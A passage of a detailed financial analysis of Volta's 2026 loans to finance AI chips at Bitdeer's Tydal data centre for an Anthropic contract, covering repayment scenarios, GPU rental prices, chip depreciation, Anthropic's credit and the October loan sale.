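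The coverage ratio is less reassuring. Without the interest on the deposit, the project would have about $1.33 billion left after running costs and would owe its lenders $1.02 billion, a ratio of 1.31. CoreWeave's lenders accepted a minimum of 1.15 when Meta was the customer but required 1.35 for weaker customers. Volta's project would fall just short of 1.35 unless lenders counted the interest on the deposit, which would lift it just above.

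If Anthropic's fee were flat, the margin would shrink slightly each year, because the rent rises 3 per cent a year. By year six the rent would be about $37 million higher than in year one.

### A late opening or a large final repayment

If all the chips started work six months late but the loan payments stayed on schedule, Anthropic would pay about $833 million in the first year, while payments on the two loans alone would total $1.02 billion. If Bitdeer had caused the delay, the rent would presumably start late too, and Volta would be about $300 million short, which is all the money it raised from investors in August. If the building were ready and the chips were late, Volta would owe a full year's rent and be about $420 million short.

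Lenders to unfinished projects usually plan for some delay. They may release the money in stages, as CoreWeave's lenders do, and require only interest payments until the site opens. If Volta had drawn both loans in full, six months of interest would still cost about $276 million. If the lenders added the chip loan's share to the debt without extending the final repayment date, the yearly payment on that loan would rise by about 12 per cent, to roughly $985 million.

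The delay's effect on income depends on Anthropic's contract. If the six-year term starts when the chips start running, Volta receives the same $10 billion slightly later. If the contract ends on a fixed date, Volta loses $833 million. If a delay lets Anthropic cancel, as happened with Lambda, Volta could lose the full $10 billion.

A large final repayment, often called a balloon, would reduce Volta's earlier yearly payments but leave it owing a large sum just as its customer contract ended.

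| | Equal payments | Half left to the end | Interest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment on the chip loan | $877 million | $643 million | $408 million |
| Left after both loans and first-year rent | $414 million | $648 million | $882 million |
| Extra chip debt due after year six | Nothing | $1.86 billion | $3.71 billion |
| The same debt per chip | Nothing | About $52,000 | About $103,000 |

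If half the principal were due at the end of the loan, the chips, by then six years old, would have to be worth half of what lenders lent on them when new, unless Volta had saved the money or could borrow again. Loans that banks sell to investment funds often leave nearly all the principal to the end. Chip lenders have more often insisted on full repayment over the loan's term, and investors nervous enough to demand 11 per cent probably wanted the same from Volta. Lenders could also reduce a balloon payment by requiring the project to use spare cash to repay principal early.

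### Four years of rent without a customer

If Anthropic's six-year contract and the lease start at the same time, Volta must pay about $1.17 billion of rent in years seven to ten with no customer committed to covering it. The letters of credit would be just enough to pay that rent if they kept their full value.

The deposit loan falls due at the end of year six, while the cash it provided is still tied up. Who bears the risk of an empty building after year six therefore depends on how Volta raises the money to repay the loan.

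Volta might have saved enough to repay the $1.3 billion deposit loan. Under the budget's assumptions, it would have a surplus of about $2.1 billion over six years, before tax and bank fees. Once it repaid the loan, the deposit would be its own money, and its owners would take the loss if the building stood empty. This works only if the owners have not already taken most of the surplus as dividends, so the loan agreement's limits on dividends matter a good deal to the deposit lenders.

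If Volta borrows again instead, the risk passes to the new lenders, who would surely ask for a signed customer first. If Volta can do neither, it defaults, and the original deposit lenders are left with a claim on cash that Bitdeer may gradually use up. Each one-dollar reduction in the letters frees a dollar to repay these lenders and shifts a dollar of risk to Bitdeer.

The chip lenders should be out of danger by then if Volta makes equal payments. With a balloon they would share the problem.

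Once Volta has repaid the chip loan, it could cover its main costs without another customer as valuable as Anthropic. Those costs are rent, electricity and staff, which would total about $380 million in year seven on the budget's assumptions. The 36,000 chips provide about 315 million chip-hours a year, so Volta would have to charge about $1.20 per chip-hour if customers used all the chips all the time, or about $1.70 at 70 per cent use.

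### What the chips would earn from someone else

Anthropic's $10 billion comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour. The project needs about $4.30 of that to cover loan payments, rent and other costs in the first year. Lenders would want to know whether other customers would pay at least $4.30 if Anthropic left early.

Older Nvidia chips probably would still have found renters in late 2026. The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation before the Vera Rubin systems Volta planned to install. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price on 28 November at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The H200, which is older still, cost $6.88 an hour.

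Other measures are much lower. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post online. The median price for chips released since 2024 was $5.45 in early November. That group includes the RTX 5090, a graphics card made mainly for gaming, which probably pulls the figure down.

| Chips | Measure | Date in 2026 | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta's chips | Contract average | August | About $5.30 |
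| B300 | Implied price | 28 November | $10.85 |
| B200 | Implied price | 28 November | $9.52 |
| H200 | Implied price | 28 November | $6.88 |
| H100 | Implied price | 28 November | $2.95 |
| H100 | Actual transactions | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| H100 | Advertised price | Mid-October | $3.53 |
| Released since 2024 | Median posted price | November | $5.45 |
| Released 2020 to 2023 | Median posted price | November | $1.60 |
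| Older chips | Median posted price | November | $1.06 |

Prices for the same chip can differ widely too. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median of 36 advertised prices was 29 per cent higher than an index of actual neocloud rentals. A forecast of Volta's income based on advertised prices could therefore be too high.

Anthropic's price looks low for new chips, but a customer that commits for six years usually pays less per hour than one that rents for a week. Volta and Anthropic may also have agreed on their price before much of the recent rise in rental prices. The investor Tunguz reports that the hourly price of a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, on an index from the data company Ornn.

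The contract's low price gives the lenders some protection while other suppliers charge more than $5.30, because Anthropic has good reason to keep the contract and Volta could replace it at a profit. That protection disappears if market prices fall. At March's $2.31, the whole site would bring in about $730 million a year at full use, less than the payment on the chip loan alone.

### How fast do AI chips lose value?

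A chip that still works can be worth little. KBRA, the agency that rated Anthropic, distinguishes between a chip's useful life, which is how long it works, and its economic life, which is how long customers will pay an attractive price for it. KBRA advises lenders to consider whether the original customer might extend its contract, whether others could use the chips, and how much power the chips need per unit of computing.

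At Tydal the electricity for one chip would cost only about 16 cents an hour, so old chips could stay profitable for years. But a data centre has a limited supply of power, and a new chip could do more work with the power and space that an old one takes up. Once the extra income from new chips exceeds the cost of buying them, an owner would do better to replace the old ones, even if they still make money.

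Sarı's figures support both sides of the argument. The median price for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22 per cent a year, despite a shortage of computing that should have supported prices. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024. Each month's median covers whatever providers were listing at the time, so some of these changes may reflect a different mix of chips and sellers.

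*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues that accountants write off older chips too quickly. It finds that among open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. People who run open-weight models need chips but not necessarily the newest, so their demand could keep older chips earning for longer. This is plausible, though Ornn Data sells data on chip prices and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

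The two positions can be reconciled, because chips appear to hold their value for several years when computing is scarce, then lose it once they are several generations old. If that pattern lasts, a loan repaid steadily over six years is fairly safe, but one that leaves a large payment until the end of year six is not. However, all of these prices come from a period of very strong demand, so they are weak evidence of what a three-year-old chip would earn in a slump.

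In the invented case below, Anthropic stops paying after three years, when Volta still owes $2.14 billion on the chip loan, or about $60,000 a chip. The lenders take over and rent out every chip for the remaining three years.

| | Prices hold at $5.30 | Prices have fallen 22 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price in year four | $5.30 | $2.53 |
| Rental income in year four | $1,671 million | $799 million |
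| Left after rent, electricity and staff | $1,316 million | $443 million |
| Payment due on the chip loan | $877 million | $877 million |

If prices hold steady, the lenders receive everything they are owed. If prices fall, the chips bring in about $820 million after costs over the three years, or 38 cents for each dollar of remaining debt. The assumed price decline is pessimistic because it applies the losses of very old chips to fairly new ones, but the assumption that the lenders find customers at once and keep every chip busy is optimistic.

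If the letters of credit covered the rent for those three years, the chip lenders would recover about 75 cents on the dollar instead. The extra $787 million would come from the deposit, so the deposit lenders would bear that loss.

Lenders to Anthropic's TPU project passed most of this risk to Broadcom. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a broader promise from Broadcom than The Paypers reported. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must then pay the senior lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Nvidia made no such promise to Volta's lenders.

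### Anthropic's ability to pay

KBRA gave Anthropic its BB+ rating in June with a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon. 许 reports in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, drawing on the Financial Times, that KBRA rated the company for the TPU project's junior debt, the part Broadcom had not guaranteed.

Anthropic gave KBRA little financial information. It provided revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but not free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it. KBRA's analysts made their own estimates and used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model. This BB+ therefore deserves less weight than one based on several years of complete accounts.

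Anthropic has since beaten the forecast it gave KBRA, with second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion against the $10.9 billion it expected. In the third quarter revenue rose by nearly half, to $16.8 billion, and the company made an adjusted profit for the second quarter running. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, and companies choose which ones. At the third-quarter rate, Volta's fee would be about 2.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

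The company also had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). 许 reports that it then had no debt on its own balance sheet, because partners and special-purpose vehicles had borrowed instead. In November Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion before fees.

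Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are larger still. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion through 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $67 billion, slightly too little to cover those payments even before staff and other costs.

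This does not mean the company is about to run out of money. Its revenue was still growing quickly, and its cash at the end of June was one and a half times those 12 months of commitments. The remaining $830 billion averages about $46 billion a year until 2045, though the payments will probably be uneven and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. The danger to lenders is that growth stops after Anthropic has spent much of its cash. It would still owe the fixed payments, which are harder to cut than hiring.

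Those commitments help to explain why investors could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion while lenders doubted it would earn an investment-grade rating. Shareholders gain if the company grows enormously, but lenders receive the same interest however well it does, so they care mostly about the chance of failure. Blackstone, one of Anthropic's largest lenders, had expected an investment-grade rating but told investors in October that the company might fall short. Seyfferth (2026), in *Anthropic-Schulden*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Wall Street expected the same in November. The three largest agencies had yet to publish ratings, and Anthropic's bankers were lobbying them for a higher rating.

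Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, thought Anthropic's shares were priced too high given the "many unknowns", including the size of the market and how well Anthropic could keep rivals out (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

These figures make the lenders' main bet look better than it could have on 14 October, because a company with so much cash is unlikely to miss an annual payment of $1.67 billion any time soon. They are less reassuring about 2031 or 2032.

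Anthropic might keep paying Volta even in bankruptcy. Under American law, a bankrupt company can usually drop contracts it no longer wants, leaving the supplier with an unsecured claim for its losses. Anthropic would probably drop its most expensive computing first. It would keep a contract at $5.30 an hour if the market price were $9, but not if it were $3.

### A shortage of computing and a single customer

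Optimists argue that lenders need not worry much about any one customer while so many others want chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, compared renting a large group of chips to buying drugs in *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rental prices have since risen further. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading AI companies soon.

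The argument is strong for the next year or two. If Anthropic had pulled out of Tydal in late 2026, Volta could probably have found another customer within months and perhaps charged more.

But the loan lasts six years, and Anthropic is most likely to stop paying in a slump, when Volta would struggle to replace it. Lenders to airlines face a similar problem, since airlines tend to fail when few others want their aircraft. 李 likewise warns that if Volta's demand or revenue falls short, its interest will be harder to pay and the chips may not be worth enough to cover the loss.

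Epoch AI's figures also show how much lenders have relied on stronger companies. Of the $49.7 billion of debt it traced to Anthropic's computing projects, only the $4.5 billion of junior TPU debt, about 9 per cent, had no support from Broadcom or Google. Volta was asking investors for a slightly larger sum without such support.

Nscale, which is building a 460-megawatt data centre that Anthropic plans to use, has sought that kind of help. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt, but the companies had not signed a deal. The interest rates on the TPU project's supported and unsupported debt differed by 2.75 percentage points, which Epoch AI treats as the most that Broadcom's support could have been worth. A guarantee that cut Volta's rate by the same amount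 would save it about $138 million a year on its two loans.

If Volta's lenders recovered only 38 cents on the dollar after a default, as in the hypothetical slump, a default risk of about 11 per cent a year would wipe out their extra return. Under Goldman's recovery forecast, it would take a risk of about 15 per cent. A risk of 11 per cent a year amounts to roughly an even chance of default over six years, and Anthropic's finances do not suggest odds nearly that bad. The more immediate risk was that Volta would open late, in which case a $300 million gap in the first year could use up its own money before Anthropic had paid for a full year of computing.

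## Mid-October to December 2026: the loan's outcome and the market after it

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold Volta's $5 billion of loans on Thursday 15 October, a day after the deadline for orders. The Business Times reports that the spread was 6.5 percentage points, the top of the range first offered. The price was 95 cents on the dollar, down from the initial 97 to 98 cents, presumably because orders at 97 cents had fallen short.

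### What the lower price cost Volta

The first terms implied a benchmark rate of about 4.5 per cent. At that rate, the four-year rule gives a yield of:

**4.5 + 6.5 + (100 − 95) ÷ 4 = 12.25 per cent**

An exact calculation gives almost the same answer if Volta repays everything at the end of six years. If it repays the loans in equal yearly instalments, investors recover the discount sooner and earn about 12.8 per cent. Either rate is among the highest anyone had paid to finance AI data centres.

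| | Volta owes | Cash at $97 to $98 | Cash at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip loan | $3.712 billion | $3.60 to $3.64 billion | $3.53 billion |
| Deposit loan | $1.3 billion | $1.26 to $1.27 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Both | $5.012 billion | $4.86 to $4.91 billion | $4.76 billion |

Volta therefore receives about $250 million less than it owes, before any fees. That is more than four-fifths of what it raised from shareholders in August. If the banks issuing the letters of credit want the full $1.3 billion on deposit, Volta has to find $65 million elsewhere. The chip loan's share of the price cut is $74 million to $111 million, which is as much as the loan provides for roughly 700 to 1,100 GPUs.

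The banks could have left the price at 97 cents and raised the spread by half a point, which would have given investors the same yield. Volta would then have paid about $25 million more in interest in the first year, lowering its coverage ratio from 1.31 to 1.28 on the budget worked out earlier. Cutting the price instead suits lenders who worry that the project might miss payments, but it's hard on a young company with little cash.

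The result also gives some idea of what the banks avoided by not guaranteeing the chip loan. Suppose they had promised Volta 97 cents on the dollar for a fee of 2 per cent, then found that investors would pay only 95. They would have lost about $74 million on the sale and collected about the same in fees, roughly breaking even after a few months' work. They were probably more afraid that too few investors would buy the loan at any price, but in October enough did.

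Before the deadline, 李 had suggested that a wider spread or a smaller loan would mean investors had limited appetite for this kind of risk, while a smooth sale would mean money was still available, perhaps at a higher cost. The result fell somewhere between the two. The banks sold the whole package without raising the spread above their original range, but they had to give up another two to three cents on the dollar.

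The Business Times does not name the buyers or say how much they ordered. Since CLO managers had objected to the deal, the most likely buyers are private credit funds, hedge funds and insurers, but the price alone cannot show which of them bought the loan.

### A penalty for repaying early

Investors won other concessions too. Volta must pay a penalty if it repays the debt early, and its interest rate will change if it obtains certain credit ratings.

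The penalty matters because much of the loan's risk comes in the first year, when Bitdeer has to finish the building and Volta has to install the chips and get them working. If that goes well, the project becomes much safer, and Volta could look for a cheaper loan to replace this one. Investors would then have taken the early risk and lost the high interest just as the risk fell.

The size of the penalty is not public. If it were 2 per cent and Volta could refinance both loans at 9 per cent instead of 11, Volta would pay a $100 million penalty upfront and save about $100 million a year in interest. It would probably still refinance, though the savings would take a year to cover the penalty. An investor who had paid $95 for $100 of the debt would have received $11 of interest and $102 of principal and penalty within a year, a return of about 19 per cent.

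The link to ratings clarifies part of the provision that DiMauro and Hoffman reported before the sale. The provision depends on ratings that Volta obtains, so a downgrade of Anthropic would not trigger it directly. It most likely lowers the interest rate if Volta gets a good rating, which would give Volta a reason to share its financial records with a rating agency.

### Did the money reach the landlord?

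The sale alone did not provide Volta with cash, because investors pay when a loan closes, often days or weeks after they commit and only once the borrower has met the remaining conditions. Volta's next step was to deposit cash with the banks so they could issue the letters of credit Bitdeer required. There appears to have been no announcement that the banks issued them.

The Business Times describes the $1.3 billion loan as money for lease payments. PitchBook's more detailed account, in which the cash stays in the bank to support the letters, fits what Bitdeer had asked for in August.

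Bitdeer's third-quarter results offer indirect evidence that the letters exist. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) relayed a summary posted on 10 November, the day of the results, which still listed Tydal as a 16-year, $4.7 billion lease of 121 IT megawatts. Bitdeer therefore does not seem to have terminated the lease, and its terms look the same as in August. This is not proof, because Bitdeer could terminate if Volta missed its deadlines but did not have to, and it could easily have given a tenant whose loans had just been sold a few more weeks.

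There is less evidence on construction. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) covers the company's mining and cloud businesses but not the building work at Tydal or any loan to pay for it. In early December, nobody outside the project could be sure whether Bitdeer would meet the 31 December deadline for the first handover.

The date matters more now that Volta has sold its debt. If both loans closed at the end of October and Volta drew them in full, interest would come to about $46 million a month, or $92 million by the end of the year. Adding the $250 million discount brings the total to about $342 million, more than Volta raised in its August funding round. Unless the lenders released the money for chips in stages or let Volta pay early interest out of the loan, Volta needed more money from its owners before Anthropic started paying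 for computing.

### Bitdeer has less cash to finish the building

Griffin (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens*, reports that Bitdeer's quarterly net loss grew to $125.5 million, from $92.3 million in the previous quarter. Revenue rose 40 per cent over the same period to $320.7 million, but gross profit was only $10.8 million. The company was running more mining machines, which raised its electricity and depreciation costs, and the average bitcoin price was lower than a year earlier.

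Bitdeer's cash is the more pressing matter for Volta. It fell from $496.3 million at the end of June to $213.7 million, including restricted cash, at the end of September. In August, Bitdeer had estimated that Volta's halls needed about another $500 million of work. Even if Bitdeer had spent the entire $283 million difference on those halls, finishing them would have taken all its remaining cash. It surely spent some of the money elsewhere, since it was also adding mining machines.

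Bitdeer also has to pay for its own GPU rental business. On 29 September it announced about $2.9 billion in customer commitments for that business (EconoTimes, *Bitdeer's September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier*, 2026). It said it had secured about 332 IT megawatts for it, nearly three times what Volta is leasing. Bitdeer cautioned that the revenue depends on the data centres being connected to power, the GPUs being installed and customers keeping their promises, which are much the same things Volta's lenders depend on.

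Bitdeer had hired banks to arrange a loan secured on Volta's rent, and this loan would solve the problem at Tydal once the letters of credit were in place. The rent is large enough to borrow against. With all four halls open, Bitdeer's share of it after property costs would be about $52 million a quarter in the first year, compared with adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) of $69.6 million for the whole company in the third quarter.

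Selling shares again would be a costly alternative. Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Has a $2.9 Billion AI Cloud Backlog*, published on 25 November, counted Bitdeer among the "penny stocks", a term that usually means shares priced below $5. Bitdeer's loss per share implies that it has about 273 million shares. To raise $250 million at $5 a share, it would have to issue 50 million more, an increase of 18 per cent.

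### AI shares fall after the sale

Volta's timing was better than it might have looked, because share prices fell sharply in November. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. By 20 November the broader S&P 500 was 11.6 per cent below its October peak, according to Insider Monkey. The Nasdaq had not recovered by 4 December, when Xinhua reported that it closed at 24,187.

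If Volta had waited for investors to read Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, the banks might have been selling the loans during the worst of the November falls. The price could have been well below 95 cents on the dollar, or there could have been no deal.

A fall in share prices does not change what Anthropic owes Volta, and Anthropic's share sale had made it much richer by the end of November. But the falls make it harder for Volta's owners to find more cash for the project and for Bitdeer to sell shares. They may also be a sign of a weaker market for computing, which would matter if Volta ever had to replace Anthropic as its customer.

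Some lenders were trying to reduce their holdings. On 6 November, Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that an unnamed seller had put about a dozen AI data-centre loans up for auction. One piece of this debt was tied to a site in Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. Oracle had issued a force majeure notice there, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from meeting its obligations.

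The auction is weak evidence of panic, because the pieces averaged only about $42 million and the seller may have reached a limit on how much AI debt it could own. But the Stargate loan is a warning to anyone lending to an unfinished site that a signed contract can leave room for argument about who pays when something goes wrong.

### Meta's name and Volta's

CoreWeave's borrowing that autumn shows how much the price of an AI loan depends on the borrower's customer. In the week of Volta's sale, yields on CoreWeave's ordinary junk bonds rose above 15 per cent, and a market measure of its credit risk reached a record. Investors were treating default as a real possibility. Yet in November, banks marketed a $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan tied to a contract with Meta at 3.25 percentage points above SOFR, and orders passed $8 billion.

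| Debt | Date in 2026 | Main source of repayment | Approximate yield or interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's junk bonds | Mid-October | CoreWeave's whole business | Above 15 per cent |
| Volta's loans | 15 October | Anthropic's fees | 12.25 per cent |
| CoreWeave's GPU-backed loan | July (closed in August) | A mix of customers | 10.4 per cent |
| CoreWeave's loan tied to Meta | November | Meta's fees | 7 per cent |

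CoreWeave appears three times, at rates that differ by about eight percentage points. Having chips as security explains some of the gap, and the dates also differ. Still, the investors who placed orders for the November loan must have been relying mainly on Meta's promise to pay, rather than on CoreWeave's financial health. They trusted CoreWeave to keep the chips running so that Meta would have to pay.

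Anthropic is a much weaker credit than Meta, but that explains only part of Volta's price. In June investors had discussed 8.75 to 9 per cent for debt that relied on Anthropic alone, and Volta paid at least 3.25 percentage points more than that.

Borrowing had also become more expensive in the meantime. CoreWeave's March loan for Meta's contracts carried a spread of 2.25 points, one point less than the November loan. If the cost of borrowing against Anthropic's payments rose by the same amount, a little over two points of Volta's yield remain unexplained. Another financing for Anthropic's chips suggests a similar gap. It reportedly offered Blackstone a yield above 10 per cent, so if that debt depended on Anthropic alone, Volta's loans yielded at most about two and a quarter points more.

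These are rough estimates. The lenders who relied on Anthropic alone in June were junior, and junior lenders charge extra for being repaid last. Volta's lenders have first claim on their security, so the part of the yield that comes from Volta could be larger than two points. The Meta loans may also differ in ways unrelated to the market.

Even so, two percentage points of interest on both loans cost about $100 million a year in total, a plausible price for the risk that Tydal opens late or that Volta can't run it properly. This part of the interest should shrink once the site is working.

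The $42 billion loan for Anthropic's chips would be a better comparison, since it has the same customer as Volta's loan and adds Broadcom's support. Banks began selling it on 5 October, but 李, writing eight days later, gave no price for it. The nearest guide is the June version of that arrangement, in which Broadcom's support lowered the rate on senior debt to 5.75 per cent, less than half the rate Volta agreed to pay.

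### How the risk can return to the banks

JPMorgan and Goldman avoided promising $3.7 billion for Volta's chips, but banks may still be exposed to that loan if they lend to the private credit funds that buy it. 李 reports a Bank of England warning about this kind of exposure.

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of Volta's chip loan at 95 cents on the dollar. It puts in $47.5 million from its own investors and borrows the other $47.5 million from a bank, with the chip loan as security. Volta then defaults. The table leaves out interest.

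| Lenders recover per $100 owed | The fund receives | The bank gets back | The fund's investors keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56, Goldman's forecast for 2027 | $56 million | $47.5 million | $8.5 million |
| $38, the slump worked out earlier | $38 million | $38 million | Nothing |

In an ordinary default the fund's investors lose most of their money and the bank loses none, but in a slump the bank loses $9.5 million on a loan it never agreed to make. The bank would be protected if the fund could repay it from other assets, and most funds hold dozens of loans. That protection is weakest for a fund that specialises in AI data centres, because its other loans would probably be in trouble at the same time.

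A bank can also lose track of how much it has at stake. It might lend to one fund that bought Volta's debt and another that bought CoreWeave's, and also help finance a building for Anthropic. Each exposure looks modest on its own, but they all depend on demand for computing.

Morgan Stanley has also paid investors to bear some of its data-centre risk, according to 李, as JPMorgan was trying to do in November. These risk transfers protect a bank only if the investor can pay when losses come. Many deals remove that worry for the bank by requiring the investor to put up the cash in advance. But if the investor borrowed the cash from a second bank, some of the risk has only moved to that bank.

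This does not mean that Volta's loans threaten any large bank, since $5 billion is small beside the roughly $600 billion borrowed for data centres and AI since the start of 2025. But the Bank of England's point applies to all of that borrowing, and it makes the banks' caution in October less reassuring, because a bank that declined to guarantee Volta's chip loan could have ended up financing one of the loan's buyers.
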